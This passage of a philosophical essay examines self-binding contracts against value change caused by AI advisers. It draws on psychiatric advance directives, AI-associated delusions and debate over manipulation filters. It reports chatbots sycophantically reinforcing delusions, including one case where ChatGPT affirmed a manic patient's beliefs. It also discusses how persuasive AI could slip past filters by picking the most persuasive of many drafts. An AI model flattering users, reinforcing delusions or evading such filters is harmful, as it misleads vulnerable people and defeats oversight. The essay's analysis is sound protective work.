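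Standing and Lawlor expect someone who has really changed her values to revise her contract before a crisis, but several survey respondents worried that they would change their minds and not get round to it. They also count desires that conflict with a patient's fundamental plans as evidence of spiralling, though someone who has given up those plans for good reasons would look inconsistent too. Standing and Lawlor accept John Stuart Mill's view that the state shouldn't enforce agreements that give up liberty irrevocably, but argue that their contracts avoid this objection because they are temporary. That argument is convincing for a patient who is stable again after two weeks, but much less so if doctors keep postponing the moment when they consider her well enough to cancel.

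Some respondents would reject a directive even if it always worked as intended. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Self-binding can be compatible with this view if it is voluntary, but even a voluntary contract is coercive when doctors enforce it.

### Illness and persuasion

The strongest psychiatric cases involve signs of illness besides the decision in dispute. Lucy hears voices and suspects people who have done nothing to her, so a psychiatrist can conclude that she is relapsing without relying on her refusal of medication. If Ruth stops giving away a tenth of her salary, that change may be the only sign that something is wrong. An enforcer who acted on it alone would be assuming that her new opinion was a symptom.

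A competence test would not help. Standing and Lawlor note that such tests assess whether a person can take in and retain information, reason about it and communicate a decision. Ruth would pass, and she would still check prescriptions as carefully as ever. Measuring degrees of competence might even favour her later self, who has heard a year of arguments about charity that her earlier self had not.

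Lucy also recovers, so she can judge the contract once the illness no longer affects her. If she renews it, that is evidence in its favour. (In dementia the person does not recover, which raises a separate dispute about which self has authority.) Ruth has no equivalent moment, because she will judge the contract by values that the year may have changed.

A long break from the adviser would be the closest equivalent to recovery. The effects of political persuasion mostly faded, so Ruth's old commitment might return during the break if repetition alone had worn it down. Its return would be a weak reason to suspect value drift, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. If her new view lasted through the break, it might be a change she endorses or just a habit.

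Ruth also lacks Lucy's experience. Lucy has relapsed several times and knows which signs came first and which drug worked. Ruth has never had an episode and has no proven treatment to request, so Standing and Lawlor's rules would not let her write a contract. The psychiatric model is a much better fit for someone who has already developed delusions during heavy chatbot use. That person could list lost sleep and secrecy as warning signs, ask a relative to take away chatbot access, and review the arrangement after recovering.

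The pause on the bridge is the most useful idea for Ruth to borrow. She could ask a friend to hold her to her donations for a few weeks if she suddenly decided to stop, and use those weeks to find out why she wanted to stop. The friend would not need to diagnose her or believe that giving was right. But a psychiatrist releases the patient when the symptoms end, and Ruth's friend would have no such signal, so Ruth would have to set the length of the pause in advance.

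## What could a person restrict, and who could enforce it?

A person can restrict which subjects she discusses with AI systems, how often and in what form she uses them, and how soon she acts on a change in her values. A friend can enforce limits on time and money fairly well. Limits on subtle persuasion are much harder to enforce, because someone or something would have to read the conversations and tell manipulation from honest argument.

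### Ruth's contract

Ruth could write the following contract in the week before she starts using her adviser. It would also need an exit clause setting out how she can loosen or end it.

1. For the next twelve months, I will not ask any AI system whether to give money away or how much, and I will instruct every one I use not to raise the subject. I can still read about it and discuss it with people. Twice during the year, Peter, who thinks I give too much, will choose something for me to read.
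2. I will use AI for work and forms on any day, but for personal matters only on Saturdays, for up to an hour. I will ask for replies of under 100 words.
3. I have attached a statement, dated 1 November, of why I give a tenth of my salary, what would change my mind and what should not.
4. If I decide to give less, I will write down my reasons that day and keep paying for sixty days. During that time I will not use AI for personal matters.
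5. Amira will keep a copy of this contract and sixty days' worth of donations. If I stop paying before the sixty days are over, she will pay the charity from that money. She does not have to decide whether I am right.

The first clause names a subject rather than a product, so Ruth can't accidentally get around it by trying a different chatbot. It doesn't restrict newspapers, books or people, so she would still hear if her charity were harming anyone. She could also learn of a sound argument through Peter's reading.

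This clause has a gap. Ruth's donations, a tenth of her salary, are probably one of the largest items in her household budget, so if she asks an adviser to find savings, it will probably suggest cutting them. She could avoid this by entering only the income left after her donations, which the adviser would treat much like income after tax. But then it couldn't warn her if the donations were pushing her family into debt, so she would have to watch for that herself.

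The second clause reduces how often small remarks can build on one another. In the earlier illustration, a daily push of 0.3 points added up to about ten. If the same push came once a week, the total would never rise much above

$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.97^7}\approx 1.6$$

This assumes that a Saturday conversation is no more persuasive than a daily one, which may be wrong if Ruth saves her worries for Saturday. The limit on length comes from the debating experiments, where the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

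Ruth's statement might explain that her money does far more for very poor people than it would for her. It might say that she would give less if her charities turned out to achieve little, or if her children went without something they needed. It might add that she wouldn't stop because other people give nothing, since she knew that when she started. The date matters because in a year she may misremember what she used to think. She should write the statement without an AI's help, since people readily adopt AI recommendations. Her list of reasons to give less can include only those she has thought of, so she should treat them as examples. Otherwise she would have to reject even the best new argument because it wasn't on the list.

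The waiting period gives the effects of repetition time to fade. If a shift shrinks to 40% of its size each month, a ten-point shift falls to 4 points after thirty days and 1.6 after sixty. The shift fades only if the repetition stops, so the clause also suspends personal conversations with AI. Ruth writes down her reasons on the first day so that she doesn't forget a good argument. If her reasons turn out to be good, the delay will have cost her about 1.6% of a year's salary.

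The deposit Amira holds has already left Ruth's account, so it pays for the donations whatever Ruth values by then. Unlike a penalty, it doesn't have to be large enough to change her mind. It fails only if Amira gives the money back, so Ruth should choose someone to hold it who has no strong views about her giving. Peter would be too willing to release her, and a friend who works for the charity might never accept that she had reconsidered.

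### Plans for people prone to psychosis

Psychiatrists have already proposed similar documents for people who develop delusions while using chatbots. *Playing with the dials of belief* defines AI-associated delusions as fixed false beliefs that a person and an AI build together, often without the other symptoms of a psychotic disorder. The paper presumes these delusions are uncommon, but no epidemiological study has counted them.

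"AI psychosis", the popular name for them, is not a diagnosis. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who directs a digital psychiatry division at a Boston hospital, says that what clinics and emergency departments see is very different from what worries the press. He and his colleagues think the label covers several distinct phenomena. Research is at an early stage, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual.

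In *Delusions by design*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about fifteen cases from case reports, news stories and early research. Some people believed they had received a spiritual revelation, others that the AI was conscious or godlike, and others that it loved them. Many first used the AI for practical tasks and became fixated later. Morrin and his colleagues think the evidence so far shows chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have had it. They also think chatbots may help some vulnerable people cope, so they don't recommend that everyone at risk avoid them.

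Instead, they propose "digital advance statements", which would have the AI a person uses follow her plan for preventing relapse. Drawing on an earlier version of the paper, Sapatkin (2025) describes what such a plan might contain in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*. The patient writes instructions for the AI while she is well, ideally with a clinician. She lists the themes of her past delusions and her early warning signs, and gives the AI "permission" to "gently intervene" if they return. She can also write a message to herself for the AI to show her if she seems to be losing touch with reality.

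These plans have no more legal force than the advance choice documents in England and Wales. An AI with permission to intervene gently has no power to overrule the patient, who can close the window or delete the instructions. But Ruth could copy the message to herself. If she began discussing what she deserves to spend, her adviser could show her a note she had written: "You wrote this on 1 November. Has anyone given you an argument since then, or have you just got used to the idea?"

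The plan depends on an AI noticing the signs and then disagreeing with its user, and current chatbots are unreliable at both. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, conclude that better prompts can't fully eliminate sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. The scoping review describes tests with simulated users whose delusions gradually worsened. Chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions expressed only indirectly. Ruth's warning signs would be even subtler, since wanting a holiday isn't delusional.

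Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, propose that developers build some of this protection into the product. When a conversation became risky, the chatbot would shift from agreeing to asking curious questions, or prompt the person to test a belief against reality. These safeguards would reach people who never write a plan, but the developer would decide which beliefs needed testing. That seems acceptable for the belief that a chatbot is a god, but would be harder to accept for a view about how much a pharmacist should give away.

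### A patient without ChatGPT

A clinical case shows a stricter restriction in practice. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. During that time he talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. Some of ChatGPT's replies gave sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most supported his beliefs. In one, it told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". He refused an antipsychotic partly because of what ChatGPT had told him.

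Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his family at first restricted his access to his laptop. The ward then added "no ChatGPT" to his care plan. He did not choose this rule, because he lacked the capacity to decide about his chatbot use at the time. After two weeks of treatment he was much better. At home he recognised that the chatbot had amplified his ideas, and he agreed to keep the restriction, which his partner also wanted. The restriction had become voluntary within weeks, but he had still not bound himself against changing his mind.

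He also had medication, sleep and therapy, and Shah and Morrin don't claim that the rule cured him. They think the drugs he had taken were the more likely cause of his illness. They acknowledge that the rule limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but defend it as proportionate, temporary and subject to review. They recommend that clinicians explore with patients a "digital safety care plan" that restricts chatbot use during acute psychosis.

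The rule was easy to understand, and hospital staff could see whether a patient was breaking it. A total ban would also protect Ruth from AI persuasion, but she would lose a year of help with her work and her children's schooling. Her contract is meant to let her keep that help, which makes it harder to check whether she is following it.

### Enforcing the contract oneself

No single enforcer could apply all of Ruth's clauses. The table shows what each could do about them.

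| Clause | Ruth alone | A friend | The AI provider | A separate AI filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed topics | Can avoid asking, but can't prevent unprompted remarks | Sees nothing unless she shares her conversations | Could instruct the AI to avoid them | Could remove or flag remarks |
| Saturdays and short replies | Can set limits and lift them | Can keep the passcode | Could lock personal use on other days | Could hold back or shorten replies |
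| Dated statement | Can reread or rewrite it | Keeps an unaltered copy | Could show it to her | Could compare conversations with it |
| Sixty-day wait | Can cancel her payments | Holds the deposit | Has no control over payments | Has no control over payments |

Some people already write contracts for themselves. One academic writer has published hers for working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which reads it from a file at the start of every session. The contract is meant to protect her thinking from laziness and flattery. It requires honesty from both sides and a log of which model did which work. Claude may refuse to continue if it judges that she is handing over thinking she should do herself. It must then record its reasons in a second log, where she can contest them, and Claude reads that log in later sessions before continuing.

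The contract's author recognises its main weakness, which is that the tendency to flatter that makes the refusal clause necessary could also stop the AI from using it. A later session might also refuse too readily. She has to keep track of deadlines and penalties herself, because between sessions the AI remembers only what is in the files. She also controls those files, so she can delete the contract at any time. Bryan and colleagues would call it a soft commitment. It may still help people who want reminders of how they meant to work, and its author describes it only as an experiment.

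One of its rules would be useful in Ruth's contract. In a long session, the software may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, and the AI must then reread the full contract before relying on any permission in the summary. A summary could also leave out Ruth's ban on a subject if her instructions appeared only at the start, so she should put them where the AI will read them every time.

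Ruth could probably enforce her own contract best in the first weeks, when she still agrees with it. She could keep the adviser off her home screen and use a phone app to limit it to Saturdays. If her values had changed by the end of the year, she would have to enforce a contract she no longer believed in.

### A friend

A friend has an advantage over any software because she sees Ruth outside the conversations. Amira might notice at dinner that Ruth has begun to describe her donations as a phase. In Shah and Morrin's case, the patient's partner had noticed his long, emotional exchanges with ChatGPT, and she and a friend went with him to hospital. A friend also doesn't need to understand AI to refuse to hand over a passcode or a deposit.

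Amira would still miss most of the persuasion because she can't see the conversations. Ruth could share them, but they will contain her children's problems and her private letters, and few friends would want to read a year of them. Amira may also find it unpleasant to refuse a calm, sensible adult access to her own money. The contract gives Amira a fixed period and a simple task, so she doesn't have to argue with Ruth about ethics every Saturday.

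Amira may also be using an AI adviser. Ulysses's crew could hold him to his plan because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens. If millions of people talk to the same few systems that lean the same way, Ruth's friends may change along with her, and Amira would then find it natural that Ruth had stopped giving. Ruth could choose someone who rarely uses AI, or at least uses a different system. It also helps to ask Amira only to follow the procedure, because she can hold the money for sixty days even if she has come to agree with Ruth.

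### The AI provider

The company that runs the AI adviser can best enforce the clauses on topics and time, because it can process every conversation on every device and decide how the AI behaves. It could offer a setting that stops the AI from discussing a subject for a fixed period, which the user couldn't immediately reverse.

Common privacy controls limit what a company stores and what an adviser can learn about its user, rather than what the adviser can say. In 2025 Wang and Kantarcioglu advised users to opt out of data sharing and personalised tracking, and to turn off their chat history where possible. These settings sometimes make answers less useful, and an adviser with no record of Ruth's budget can still tell her that she deserves a holiday. Standing instructions, like those in the academic writer's file, can cover a subject directly. But the user can edit them in a moment, so for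 someone who expects her values to change, they are more a reminder than a restriction.

A provider that wants Ruth to keep using its product has little reason to lock her out on weekdays, or to refuse when she asks it to lift a rule. Wang and Kantarcioglu describe sycophancy as one of the tactics companies use to keep people engaged. A provider might enforce such limits if enough customers chose it because it did, as savers sometimes choose accounts that restrict withdrawals.

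Even a willing provider can change the adviser while the contract is in force. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) gives three examples. In February 2023 an update to Replika, an AI companion app, removed sexual role-play, and users found that companions they had known for months or years had become cold and distant. Character.AI tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, after which some characters became evasive. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

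Lange argues that the provider has a power that nobody has in an ordinary friendship. The provider can change how the AI behaves from outside the relationship, where the user can't confront the provider. If a friend becomes dismissive, the user can ask her why, but if an update makes the AI dismissive, the AI can't answer for the change because it didn't make it. Lange thinks it is wrong, unless other considerations outweigh this, to keep that power while designing a product that encourages people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship.

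Part of this argument may not apply to Ruth, who wants help with forms rather than a companion. Lange extends it to assistants with long memories that people come to depend on, but not to calculators. The practical problem remains even if she expects no loyalty from her adviser. She may test it carefully in November, using questions where she has no stake, and be talking to a quite different system in March. An update could also change how well the AI follows her instructions. A contract should require a new test after every major update, which Ruth can arrange only if the provider announces them.

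Lange proposes that providers give notice of changes to an AI's personality, let users opt out for a time, and submit updates that affect established users to independent review. He accepts that these measures would reduce the provider's power without removing it. If Ruth ran an AI system on her own computer, no company could alter it, but her later self could. To prevent that, she could ask Amira to set the administrator's password. Running the system herself wouldn't make its arguments safer, since even a model small enough to run on a laptop can be very persuasive.

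### Switching to another product

Even if one provider enforces Ruth's contract, she can open a rival's chatbot in another tab. She may also break the contract without meaning to, because search engines and word processors now include AI systems. A restriction on her phone or home network would cover more products than a setting in one account, but it would not cover her computer at work.

Switching can also protect people. After recovering, Shah and Morrin's patient gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested seeing a doctor or another healthcare professional. If he had consulted it while he was ill, he would at least have had a second opinion. A contract that forbids a person to use any other system could leave her dependent on the worst one. Ruth's first clause avoids this by barring a subject on every system while letting her choose which one to use.

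Providers could close the gap together by checking a shared register of people who had asked for restrictions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss identity binding, which might help because it links an AI agent or its actions to a verified person or company. They propose it mainly for accountability, such as tracing scams, and note that the link need not be public. A self-binding register would use the same kind of link to recognise Ruth wherever she logged in, but it could not restrict a model running on her own laptop. It would also list the subjects on which people consider themselves easy to influence, which would help anyone who obtained the list to manipulate them.

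A register seems excessive for Ruth. The sixty-day wait covers most of what she fears, because restrictions on action don't depend on knowing where an influence came from. Amira's deposit goes to the charity whichever system persuaded her to stop.

### A separate AI filter

A filter is a second AI system that reads the adviser's replies before Ruth does. It could delete a remark about her donations, add a warning, or count such remarks for Amira. Chan and colleagues describe a similar "oversight layer" for AI agents, which lets a user or another party intervene in what an agent does. They note that such a layer is useful even if few other people adopt one. The same is true of a filter. Ruth could use one without asking her adviser's provider for anything, as long as the adviser's software allowed another program to read the replies.

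She would have to get the filter from a different company from the adviser's, or an update could change both systems at once. The filter would also need to be good enough to recognise what the adviser was doing. Simple rules would catch the word "donation" but miss a series of kind remarks that never mention giving, about how tired she seems and how long it has been since she had a holiday.

### Christiano and Dai on filters

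Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, disagree about whether any filter could catch that sort of influence. In an online discussion of Christiano's story about a future with very capable AI, Dai asked how people in that future would avoid manipulative messages without retreating into a bubble. Christiano answered that automated systems would usually look at a message first and tell him its intended effect, so he could decide whether to read it.

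His main argument is that attack and defence need about the same ability. To manipulate someone, an attacker has to predict that a particular message will make the target do something for reasons they would not endorse. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn the target. If the message would lead the target to a false conclusion, the defender can explain the error, and if it threatens them, the defender can help them keep to their policy on threats.

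Besides filtering, Christiano wanted people who sought his attention to usually put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that a failed attempt at manipulation would cost them something even if his filter caught it late. He compared the problem to computer security. He thought it might be too hard for civilisation to handle, but it didn't look especially hard to him in principle.

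Dai asked how this would work against an attacker who never obviously lies. Suppose someone tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts a certain moral theory and starts spreading it. Each message would look like part of a normal discussion about what is right. It might contain a philosophical mistake that neither Christiano nor his filter could detect. Dai thought that detecting such mistakes reliably would require knowing which kinds of reasoning lead to true answers in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out.

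Dai then suggested a filter himself, though it worried him. It would model what an uncorrupted Wei Dai would naturally say and treat anything far outside that as a sign that someone had manipulated him. But an uncorrupted person also changes his mind, so the filter must predict how he would change. If he came to an unexpected conclusion by honest thought, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI suspicious and could get him blocked. People would then learn to say what the filters expected.

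In that world, Dai argued, moral progress would depend more on what the filters let through than on what people thought. An early mistake in the models could become permanent. Correcting it would require persuading other people that the filters were wrong, which is also what an attacker would try to do. He also worried about people asking AI to protect their values from drift when nobody can reliably tell drift from philosophical progress.

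Ruth could make this mistake with her dated statement. If she set a filter to compare each conversation with the statement and remove whatever pulled her away from it, the filter would preserve her values as they were on 1 November. It would remove sound arguments along with misleading ones, and she would not know they had existed.

Christiano replied that a filter should directly assess what a message does to its reader, without having to judge whether the sender has been corrupted. In his simple example, his AI tries to act on the judgement he would reach by ideal deliberation, but can observe only the judgement he actually reaches. An attacker sends him a message to distort that judgement. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, it can predict the distortion and give his judgement correspondingly less weight. The attacker therefore can't shift the AI's estimate of the ideal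 judgement in any direction the attacker could have predicted.

The perfect updater in the worked example reasons the same way. The filter does the discounting for a person who can't do it herself. Christiano admitted that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and that deliberation may be something people do together. If so, other people's conclusions are also evidence, and an attacker may have information about those people that the filter lacks.

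He then considered the kind of attack Dai had described. An attacker might generate several natural-sounding replies and always send the one that pushes the target furthest towards some conclusion. An honest person could have written any of the replies, but the choice among them is biased. Hackenburg and colleagues have since used nearly the same method to make models more persuasive, choosing among at least twelve drafts at every turn.

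Christiano thought a capable filter would eventually notice. It could tell that each message pushed towards the conclusion, though not at first whether this was chance. Suppose that half of honest replies about Ruth's spending favour keeping more money and half favour giving it away. An attacker with twelve drafts to choose from would nearly always have one that favoured keeping it. Ten such replies in a row would happen by chance in about one in a thousand conversations, so the filter would have good reason to be suspicious.

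But the filter needs an accurate estimate of how often honest replies lean that way. If keeping more money were the wiser choice for Ruth, honest replies might favour it 90% of the time. Ten in a row would then happen in 35% of honest conversations, so such a run would prove very little. Christiano recognised that the attacker has seen the drafts he rejected while the filter has no access to them, so it may be unable to tell a biased selection from an honest discussion that rightly reaches the same conclusion. Christiano thought this could happen only if the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew and the reader and his AI did not, or if the reader wanted to defer to a process that involved other people.

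Christiano and Dai were partly discussing different situations. Christiano was thinking of people under attack while going about their ordinary business, and he hoped humanity could put off its hardest moral questions until a dangerous period was over. Dai was thinking of people who were trying to answer those questions together and had to rely on one another. Christiano said he was more concerned about whether people would wait, or would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them.

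Christiano's reply is convincing for messages that work through lies, threats or errors that a competent reader could identify. It is much less convincing for moral persuasion, where the filter needs an independent way to judge where honest reasoning would lead. People also most want to hear from others on moral questions, so the exception he allowed may cover much of what a contract like Ruth's is for. His argument also assumes that the filter is as capable as the attacker, but a large company may be able to run an adviser far more capable than any filter Ruth could afford.

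Ruth could recover some of the missing information by having her filter send the same questions to several unrelated AI systems and compare their answers with her adviser's. If the others mentioned her donations one time in ten and her adviser did so every Saturday, she would have reason to ask why. The comparison could reveal a leaning particular to her adviser, but not one that all the systems shared.

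She could also limit the filter to sending her and Amira a monthly count of remarks for and against giving. Both of them could check the count against the original conversations, whereas she couldn't see the mistakes of a filter that deleted remarks. But the filter would lose most of its power to protect her during a conversation, and people have mostly ignored warning labels. The count would be most useful during the sixty-day wait, when Ruth has to work out whether she heard a good argument or just the same suggestion many times.

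## May the later self override the earlier one?

A later self who is thinking clearly, and whose values have changed permanently, may usually override the contract, but not straight away. At first, she and others might not be able to tell whether her values changed for good reasons. A friend can fairly hold her to the contract for a few weeks while they find out, but holding her to it for years is much harder to justify.

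In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. They could trust the one who gave the original order, because the Sirens' effect on him would soon pass. The choice is harder if the later self never changes back.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to let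 him revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife might well regard herself as still bound. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes a friend has promised to withhold can't release the friend from the promise, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the nobleman is thinking clearly, and most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from their promises to him. If his wife believes this too, she is still bound only if the man she promised is, in some sense, not the man who is now asking.

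Parfit's theory of personal identity explains how that could be. On his view, a person survives much as a nation does, through continuities that come in degrees. Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life. Where these connections are weak, it can be accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self, just as historians distinguish Anglo-Saxon from medieval England. The wife's promise would then be like a promise to someone who has died and can no longer release her from it. Parfit claims only that his view makes this conclusion more plausible.

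The same reasoning limits what the young man could do. Parfit allows that a person who makes a promise can plausibly be said to bind only his present self. If the older man is so different from the young man that he can't release his wife from her promise, the young man may also have had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. *Parfit and the Russians*, a 1989 reply, argues that the case is more complex than Parfit supposed and that living in his world might be far harder than he allows.

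Sympathy for the peasants may also explain why many readers side with the wife. Suppose instead that the young man had been a cynic and made her promise never to let him give anything away. If he later became generous, few people would want her to stop him, even though her promise would be just as serious and he would have changed just as much.

Parfit's argument does little to support Ruth's earlier self. After a year with the adviser, Ruth will have the same memories, job and children, so the psychological connections between her earlier and later selves will be strong. She could declare that giving a tenth of her salary is essential to who she is, as the nobleman did with his ideals, but people could say the same of any opinion they wanted to make permanent.

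### Earlier wishes in dementia

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986) gives earlier decisions more authority only in some circumstances. He asks why anyone should respect a decision that is bad for the person who makes it. He rejects the answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them, as many smokers do. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values and sense of character.

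On this view, someone with serious dementia has lost the ability that autonomy protects. Other people must still look after her interests, but autonomy gives them a reason to follow the decisions she made about this situation while she was competent, rather than her present demands. Dworkin calls this "precedent autonomy". He accepts that it could require doctors to let a patient die even as she pleads to live, although he thinks they might have other reasons to treat her.

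But precedent autonomy would not bind Ruth's later self, because she will still be in charge of her life. For Dworkin, past decisions bind a person only if he did not change his mind while he was still in charge of his life. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If an accident leaves the man deranged and he demands blood, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. But if the man is thinking clearly and finds that he wants to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is sure he will be appalled the next day.

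Dworkin does suggest that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices break radically with the values of his earlier life, and someone could use this against her. Doctors have other evidence of dementia, but if such a break were enough by itself, any sincere conversion would count as incapacity.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, gives more weight to the present patient. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Her debate with Dworkin centres on Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy, and on what doctors should do if Margo had earlier asked not to be kept alive in that condition.

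Dworkin answers by distinguishing experiential interests from critical interests. As Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, experiential interests are in things that matter for the pleasure they give, such as a round of golf for a casual player. People are worse off when their critical interests go unmet, and Dworkin generally gives these interests priority. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thinks it would be cruel to make Margo live through a period of life that conflicts with her critical interests, even if she has forgotten them.

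In a presentation on *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser gives three reasons to limit directives like Margo's. People face barriers to making an informed choice, they are poor at predicting life with dementia, and the directives may harm people living with it. She also raises the possibility of discrimination against the later self. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that they keep some right to make present decisions because of the sense of liberty it brings.

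These objections to Dworkin's view apply even more strongly to Ruth. She will still be able to form critical interests, and in November she can't predict very well what it will be like to hold different values. The case for following the earlier self is also unusually strong in dementia, because the patient has lost abilities since she made her decision, whereas Ruth will have lost none and may have learned a great deal.

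### Is one of them the real self?

Someone might defend the contract by saying that the earlier Ruth is the real one. Schelling (1982) considers this kind of answer in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* and comes to doubt it. He begins with a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what is about to happen and begs them to stop.

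Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because if he were Ahab, he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would no longer be in pain. If the other leg also needed burning, he might want to take his thanks back. He concluded that he could take sides, as he was doing in comfort, but could not tell whether an hour of extreme pain was worse than losing his life.

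Elster suggested that the authentic self is typically the one who plans ahead, while the other thinks only about the present episode. This test works well for someone who sets an alarm clock across the room and then wants to stay in bed. But Ruth's later self could plan just as carefully as the earlier one, for example by putting the money she used to give away into her pension. Acting first doesn't make a self authentic either. Schelling warns that if the law enforced such commitments, the "wrong" self might act first and protect its ability to keep liquor in the office.

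He suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. A patient may beg every night to die and be relieved every midday that nobody listened. The people around the patient then have to treat two conflicting sets of needs fairly, instead of deciding which self is authentic. Sebo (2014) takes this idea further in *The Just Soul*, arguing that a person's day self and night self can be continuous in body, mind and life story and still owe each other justice.

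It is easier to be fair to both selves when they alternate, as the patient's do. Ruth's earlier values may never return, so if she overrides her earlier self now, she may have no chance to make up for it later. Her earlier wishes can still matter, just as people can have reason to respect a dead person's wishes about her money. But it would be odd to let earlier wishes completely control a living person who now disagrees.

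### What the later self has learned

The later self can also say that she knows more. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Some of these experiences also teach things that people can't learn in any other way. Someone without children can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but still not know what it will be like to love her own child. Similarly, when Ruth binds herself in November, she is judging a point of view she has never held, while a year later she will have held both that view and her earlier one.

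Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes a slower kind of change that she calls aspiration. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she only partly understands. For example, someone who finds classical music dull may keep going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard says an aspirant struggles to stay interested and keeps trying to get things right without knowing exactly what that would involve. The change is her own work and not simply something done to her.

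Ruth could change in this way. Suppose she starts visiting her widowed mother every week, at first out of duty. After some months, she comes to think that looking after one person well matters in a way she had never appreciated, and she wants to pay for her mother's care with some of the money she would otherwise give away. She couldn't have listed this in November as something that would change her mind, because she didn't yet understand it. A contract that let her change course only for reasons she recognized in November would stop her acting on what she had learned.

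The later self also has to live with the results. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends a "right to an open present", a future self's claim to act on her own principles. It adds that the present self must not destroy the conditions a person needs to pursue any principles at all. A contract that cost Ruth a few weeks of donations would hardly threaten this right, but one that gave away a tenth of her salary for life would threaten it.

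Experience shaped her earlier values too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. It also cites research suggesting that asking people what they prefer partly creates the preference. Twelve years of giving may have strengthened Ruth's belief in giving, and writing her dated statement may have strengthened it again. If outside influence were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit most of the values anyone holds.

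### Approval that the influence produced

Relying on the later self is a problem because the influence may have produced her approval. Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, meant to steer people without removing options. One way to judge a nudge is to ask the person afterwards whether it was legitimate. Paul and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, pointed out that this test often seems to fail when the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values. She may approve of the nudge only because it changed her. An adviser that manipulated Ruth more thoroughly would therefore be more likely to pass the test.

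Having held both points of view is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person who joins a cult has lived both inside and outside it, but she may misremember her old life or see it only as the cult describes it. A year of one-sided arguments could leave Ruth knowing more arguments but understanding the question less well.

But none of this shows that her new values are wrong, or that she should follow her old ones. To settle that, she and Amira need a test that doesn't depend on how satisfied she is.

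### Four ways Ruth might stop giving

Such a test could be based on the new value itself, the process that produced it, or whether both selves can accept a common standard for judging the change. Suppose that after a year Ruth wants to stop her donations. The table shows the result of each test for four possible histories, using her dated statement as the test of the value itself.

| What changed her mind | Does the new value fit her statement? | Was the process acceptable? | Could both selves accept the change? |
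|---|---|---|---|
| A sound argument she had never considered, in a book from Peter | No | Yes | Yes |
| A year of remarks about what she deserves | No | No | No |
| A sound argument about her mother, from an adviser that secretly earns commission from a care agency | No | No | Yes, if the argument survives checking |
| A mistaken argument from an honest adviser, which nobody can yet refute | No | Yes | Yes, until someone finds the mistake |

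### Judging the value itself

The simplest test is to judge the new value itself, and it works in extreme cases. If Ruth came to enjoy cruelty, her friends could resist the change without first investigating how it happened. But most changes are less extreme, and then the result depends on whether the test uses her earlier or later values. All four versions of Ruth fail by her November statement, including the one who got a sound argument from Peter, but all four would pass by her new values.

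Written values also leave things out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how people who express their values in simple, explicit terms, such as school grades, can stop noticing what those terms miss. A student who cares about her grades may lose interest in anything that doesn't raise them. Similarly, Ruth's statement covers the poor and her children but not her mother, so rereading it could distract her from a duty she would have recognised immediately if asked.

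### Judging the process

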